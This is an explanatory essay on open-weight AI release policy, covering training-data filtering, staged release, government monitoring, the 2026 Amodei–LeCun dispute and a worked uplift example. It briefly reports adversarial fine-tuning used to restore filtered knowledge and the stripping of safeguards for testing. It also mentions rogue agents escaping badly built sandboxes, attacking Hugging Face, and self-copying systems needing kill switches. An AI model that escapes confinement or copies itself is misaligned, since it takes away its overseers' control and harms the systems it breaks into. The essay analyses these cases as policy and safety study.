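Removing a subject from a model's training data leaves less for an attacker to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They used automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They then attacked the models by training them on the missing subject.

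The filtered models scored close to random guessing on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats (roughly two thousand books), more than ten times what earlier defences could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing required.

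Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the only safeguard so far that seems to work reasonably well after people download a model's weights, but it has two large gaps. The filtered models could still use dangerous papers that someone gave them, so they might help an attacker who can't understand those papers. The models were also small. Muse Spark Open has more than a hundred times as many weights, and a much larger model trained on far more chemistry and medicine might find it easier to work out what the filter had removed.

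Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can remove most writing about dangerous viruses and still build a good assistant for an accountant. Knowledge of software flaws is hard to separate from knowledge of software, and a model trained without any text about insecure code would write poor code. Developers also have to choose the filter before training starts, so it can't help with models they have already built.

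In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentions another approach, "modular training strategies", which Anthropic studied with AE Studio. He calls such methods promising for open models but does not claim that they work yet.

### Release only after a delay

A developer can let the people who maintain important software use a model before it publishes the weights. They can then find and repair some of the flaws the model would have found for criminals before criminals can download it.

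In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model with 1.5 billion weights, in stages. It published successively larger versions between February and November, then reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics call this a false alarm, with some justification, since nobody now considers GPT-2 dangerous. But the nine-month delay did little harm, and OpenAI could not have known in February how the release would turn out.

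Delaying a model's public release helps only if defenders use the time. A software company that gets a list of flaws can repair them in weeks, but knowing that scam letters will soon be more convincing doesn't help a pensioner. A few months would barely matter for biological threats if a vaccine takes most of a year. The developer also has to choose who gets early access, and it will leave out people who turn out to need it, as closed providers did with Hugging Face's investigators.

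Delaying one company's release does little good if another company publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Two of Amodei's other proposals, enforcing limits on chip sales to China and stopping industrial-scale copying of American models, would lengthen the delay for everybody. He says the chip limits would also indirectly reduce the risk of misuse by hampering the training of models that American law can't reach. They also protect Anthropic from competitors, though he says that is not his aim.

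### Have the government watch, and keep the power to act

In July 2024 the US government decided, for the time being, not to restrict open weights. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department for advice in an executive order of October 2023. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) responded with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

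NTIA found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were necessary, or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence about what open models can do, compare it with warning signs chosen beforehand, and be ready to act if those signs appeared, possibly by restricting access to some models. NTIA assumed that the need for restrictions could change as models improved, and Meta's leaders assumed the same in their more careful statements.

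The US government has since kept some monitoring of models but little else from these proposals. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. A Biden export rule from the same month controlled the weights of the strongest closed models but exempted published ones, and Trump's Commerce Department announced in May that it would withdraw the whole rule. In July 2025 the administration's AI plan told agencies to encourage open-weight models. But the Commerce Department kept its testing centre, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Kimi K3 with AISI in 2026.

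Officials still measure what open models can do, but they have not agreed on which results would make them act. When K3 alarmed them, they considered sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American models, according to Axios. Those sanctions would punish theft whether or not the copied model was dangerous. Amodei writes that the administration has recently moved towards testing models before release, which is closer to what NTIA had in mind.

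To act in time, officials would have to test weights before the developer publishes them, and that would turn NTIA's advice into a threshold.

### Publish freely and secure the systems built on top

LeCun treats the model as a component. In his view, a company publishes the weights, and whoever builds a product from them limits what the product may do, confines it and checks its actions. He blames this year's incidents with rogue agents on badly built sandboxes, and he has long argued that future systems should pursue goals within limits their engineers build in. He compares this work to the gradual improvement of jet engines.

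This is sound engineering for dealing with accidents. At the 2023 hearing, Russell asked for something similar, a kill switch that operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. If OpenAI's agents had had such a switch in July 2026, the attack on Hugging Face might have ended in minutes. Liability could give companies a reason to install one. Hawley and Blumenthal had by then introduced a bill to let Americans sue companies that develop or deploy AI.

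LeCun's approach does not restrain criminals, who would leave out the limits. Russell gave the senators a more drastic proposal, that computers should run only programs they can verify as safe. A criminal would then need his own hardware, which Russell thought would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. This could in principle restrain even a downloaded model, but it would mean rebuilding most of the world's computing. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as safe, and people who like open weights because they dislike gatekeepers would strongly object.

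### The dispute of 2026

Companies had for some time been accusing one another of using safety to shut out open models. In August 2025 Amodei called open source a "red herring", arguing that language models are opaque. Nvidia responded by criticising "regulatory capture against open source", according to Fortune (2025). Regulatory capture is when an industry or its biggest firms bend the rules in their own favour. That November, Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out with the help of AI, and Senator Chris Murphy expressed alarm. LeCun, then still at Meta, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025).

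On 22 July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two leading American laboratories as sharing a position against open models, and noted that companies with closed models stood to benefit from more scrutiny of open ones. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published the open letter against restrictions. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation and the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, although Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that both offer mostly closed models.

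Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent a government ban on open models. He thought the worry was reasonable after the US government moved to block foreigners from using two models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The signatories conceded the main point against them, writing in the version that Microsoft and others published that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". They still argued against prohibition, on the grounds that attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need models that are just as good. They asked for cheaper computing for start-ups, shared datasets and testing tools, and protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but did not propose any test that a model should have to pass before release. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to the makers and users of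 both open and closed models, wrote in support that the world "needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models", according to Fortune (2026).

Amodei's reply is more moderate than his opponents suggest. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He opposed banning American firms from using Chinese models because a ban would protect American AI companies from competition and would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

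His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build better AI than America's, and he thinks publishing weights makes no difference to that risk. His second concern is misuse, for which he proposes the same remedy he proposed to the Senate in 2023. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would have to be tested, and weaker models would be exempt.

According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X in August that people were presenting a false choice between regulation that concentrates power and wide distribution of AI.

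None of this persuaded LeCun. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun, in the October interview where he called Amodei "deluded", also described effective altruism as "super toxic". In a 22 November post reproduced by NDTV, he wrote that Amodei's "spiel since GPT-2" had been about "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and Amodei would stay in control. He added that Amodei had left OpenAI because he wasn't going to have control there. He returned to his printing-press comparison, likening a ban on open models to the Ottoman Empire banning the press for Arabic.

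The October and November charges are hard to reconcile, because a deluded man believes his own warnings and a man who exaggerates dangers to get his rivals banned presumably doesn't. NDTV also notes that the Ottoman history is more complicated, since printers were working in Arabic in Aleppo by 1706 and historians doubt some accounts of the earlier bans.

Outsiders can't check Amodei's motives, but they can compare some of LeCun's allegations with the record. At the 2023 hearing, Amodei said that open source was good for most of science and that the open models of the day posed relatively limited risks. He was concerned about where things were heading, because once a company releases a model "it's entirely out of your hands". Bengio, an academic who wasn't selling a chatbot, asked for tighter limits on publishing than Amodei did, which would be odd if warnings about open weights were only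 a commercial tactic.

LeCun has a better case that the dangers were exaggerated, at least in biology. Amodei told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks, and that AI could already supply part of it, unreliably. He saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would supply the rest and let many more people carry out large attacks. Those three years ended in July 2026. The best trial so far found no significant gain for novices, though it was small and used models from 2025. Events have not borne out Amodei's warning, although he was describing a risk and so hasn't been proved wrong. Warnings about hacking have proved much more accurate.

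LeCun is also partly right about the effect of Amodei's proposal, whatever the motive. Suppose two companies train equally capable models that know enough to help with a serious attack. One company keeps its model behind filters and passes a test of what users can get out of it. The other plans to publish its weights, so its testers have to assume the filters are gone, and it fails. The same rule applies to both, but only the first company may release its model as planned. In August, Astral Codex Ten called Anthropic's support for open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei can honestly say he opposes a ban on open weights as a category and still favour a rule that would stop companies from publishing the strongest ones.

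Whether that would be capture or ordinary caution depends on how much harm the model would do, which a test could help estimate. The test would be easier to trust if the people running it had no stake in closed models.

### One model, six options

A hypothetical new model gives moderate help with hacking and none with biology. The numbers in this example are invented. Of every 100 amateurs who try to break into a poorly defended company, 10 succeed using a search engine and the models they can already download. The new model, as its developer built it, refuses most such requests, and 11 succeed with it.

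The developer tests the model without safeguards by making the most dangerous copy it can. With this copy, 16 amateurs succeed, an uplift of six percentage points compared with one point in the ordinary test. The developer should also check whether the copy still gives no help with biology.

One proposed condition is a limit on uplift, meaning how much a model improves someone's ability to do serious harm. A developer whose model scored between five and ten points could publish the weights under a ten-point limit but not under a five-point one. Science doesn't determine the right limit, so it matters that someone sets it before seeing the score. If the model exceeded the limit, the developer could still offer it on its own servers, where the uplift is about one point, but a hospital that wanted to keep its records in-house would have to use a weaker model.

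Filtering the training data would do little for this model, because it is already harmless in biology, and removing its knowledge of software flaws would make it far less useful to programmers.

**A delay before release** would give software companies time to fix flaws that the model finds. Suppose it can find 1,000 flaws in common software, and over six months companies use it to fix 800 of them. If the average organisation installs half the fixes, it is still open to 600 flaws, made up of the 200 that nobody fixed and 400 that it hasn't patched. If the extra break-ins fall in proportion, the uplift drops from six points to 3.6, which is under the stricter limit. But a clinic that installs none of the fixes is still open to all 1,000 flaws, and the published fixes now show attackers where to look.

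If 10,000 amateurs attempt a break-in every year and the model raises the number who succeed from 1,000 to 1,600, government monitoring would probably detect the increase, though the police might struggle to show which model was responsible. Officials could then block the developer's next release but not this one.

Companies that use the model as an agent would have fewer accidents if they secured the systems around it and confined it well, but the 16 amateurs would still get in.

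A sensible developer would test a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, give software companies six months to fix vulnerabilities, test again, and publish the weights only if the result fell below a limit announced beforehand. For this model, most of the reduction in risk would come from the delay, because people can repair software. If the model instead gave moderate help with biology and none with hacking, six months would change almost nothing, and the developer would have to filter the training text or keep the weights private.
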